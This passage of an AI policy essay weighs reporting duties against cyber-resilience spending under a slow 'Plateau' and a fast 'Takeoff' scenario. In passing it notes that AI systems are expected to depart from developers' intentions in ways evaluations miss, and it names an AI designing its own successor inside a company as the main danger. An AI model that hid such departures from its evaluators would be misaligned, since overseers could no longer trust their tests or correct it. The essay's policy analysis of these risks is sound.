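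False reassurance does the most damage in Takeoff. In August 2026, IFP reported that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent acceleration in AI progress. METR's later assessment of Anthropic found a clear acceleration inside the company, so an official who had relied on the public benchmarks would have felt safer than the evidence justified. Evaluations of behaviour can also mislead. Both groups in the Asterisk essay expect AI systems to keep departing from their developers' intentions, often in ways that evaluations miss.

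Evaluators can help by stating which dangers their tests would probably have missed and by testing unreleased models too. Governments can also avoid making basic protections depend on a warning. For example, a hospital should repair its software even if the latest evaluation was reassuring.

Compliance burdens matter most in a slow world, where the information is less urgent. The Centre for Future Generations worries that unclear digital rules drive European startups abroad, and notes that about 30 percent of the most valuable ones moved away between 2008 and 2021. However, it also uses this figure to argue for a single capital market, so the figure doesn't show how much regulation contributed, let alone reporting duties. The American order on automated-vehicle crashes gives a better idea of how much work reporting takes. Before regulators loosened it, companies spent an average of roughly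 300 hours a year on the paperwork. A car company can manage that, but it could be a burden for a startup with five employees.

Legislators can exempt small developers, accept a report written for another country, and ask for reports less often if the results hardly change. The exemption has a drawback in Plateau, where many of the risks come from open models, because some of those models' developers may be small enough to qualify.

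Resilience policies can backfire too. The centre warns that an AI-powered defence system is a valuable target for hackers. Good defences may also lead a government to tolerate faster AI development. IFP recognises that resilience could raise the point at which slowing down becomes necessary. Tolerating faster development is reasonable if the defences work as well as officials believe, but dangerous otherwise.

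### Two policies, a slow scenario and a fast one

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a way to find where a proposal fails. Supporters of the proposal write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. As they write, they keep asking "what happens next?" and check that everyone in the story is acting in their own interests.

The project gives the example of making AI companies legally liable for harm. In its story, a company's AI is speeding up research fiftyfold, nobody knows whether the AI is safe, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit does not change what the company does next. For a policy that is not meant to solve the whole problem, the project suggests a gentler test, in which supporters find a story where the policy would matter and then ask how much they had to distort their expectations to get there.

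The method can be applied to one information policy and one resilience policy. The information policy requires leading AI companies to send a government agency confidential quarterly reports on how much AI is speeding up their research. The resilience policy is Operation Patchlight, a three-year programme that IFP supports. It would use advanced AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software, and give security tools and free computing power to operators of critical infrastructure.

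**Plateau.** The first reports arrive in 2027 and show that AI makes research somewhat faster. The speedup hardly changes for two years. If legislators had been planning strict limits on automated research, they can now drop them, and the reports have prevented a serious mistake. If they had no such plans, officials file the reports and nothing happens. Meanwhile, criminals are using open models from developers too small to report. In this scenario, the reports are useful only if an important decision depended on them.

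Operation Patchlight repairs flaws that those criminals would otherwise have found. Some hospitals don't install the repairs, and attackers study each repair to learn how to break into systems that lack it, so the programme also has to pay for installation. It then prevents break-ins every year, and this doesn't depend on any unlikely events.

**Takeoff.** Between January and April 2027, AI goes from doubling the speed of one company's research to quadrupling it. The company wants to stay below an official threshold, so it has an incentive to report the lowest estimate it can defend. The agency reads the figures in May. The company doesn't intend to slow down because a rival is close behind, and if the agency can't force it to, the reports affect the outcome no more than the threat of lawsuits did. A better outcome requires monthly reports, an outside check on the estimates and a rule that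 sets out the response in advance. For example, the rule might require independent approval for each major training run once research passes a certain speed. These measures are all plausible, but they have to be in place before January.

Operation Patchlight has barely begun by then. IFP estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months, which would multiply them more than a hundredfold during the programme. Defenders can use the same models, and they have a head start because Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the best American ones. The programme therefore protects hospitals from outside attackers for a while, but it does little about the main danger in this scenario, which is an AI system designing its own successor inside the company.

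The AI Futures Project used the same method on its own plans. While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, it realised that the two countries would have no good way to check each other's compliance, so it added a crash programme on verification earlier in the story. The project also warns that people can become too confident in a scenario because they have imagined it in detail. Writing a scenario can help find what a policy is missing, but it can't show how likely the policy is to succeed.

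### What to pay for next

Information and resilience are mostly complements. Reports of attacks show defenders what to repair, and stronger defences give a government more time to respond to a warning. Information and resilience are also partial substitutes, since a government with good defences loses less if it guesses the scenario wrong, as in the worked example. Sometimes a single purchase provides both. For example, IFP recommends spending $80 million a year on a system that would look for new diseases by sequencing genetic material from travellers, patients and wastewater. It would give warning of both engineered and natural pandemics.

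A reporting duty and better hospital security compete less for resources than it might seem, because they draw on different ones. A reporting duty costs a government little money but may require a political fight with powerful companies, while better hospital security needs a lot of money but hardly anyone opposes it.

A government should first pay for enough experts to understand the reports it already receives. IFP's minimum budget for CAISI is $84 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of securing a country's infrastructure. The next large sum should go to resilience, starting with cyber defence. The Centre for Future Generations gave it the top rating for both urgency and political tractability, and it helps in Plateau without any further decision.

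Political effort is better spent on policies that generate information, as long as they include a way to act on it. The most valuable addition would be regular access to data on automated research inside AI companies, with a response set in law in advance. Another general disclosure law would add much less. People who think Takeoff could begin within a year or two have a strong reason to put data access and a preset response first, because a three-year repair programme might not finish in time.
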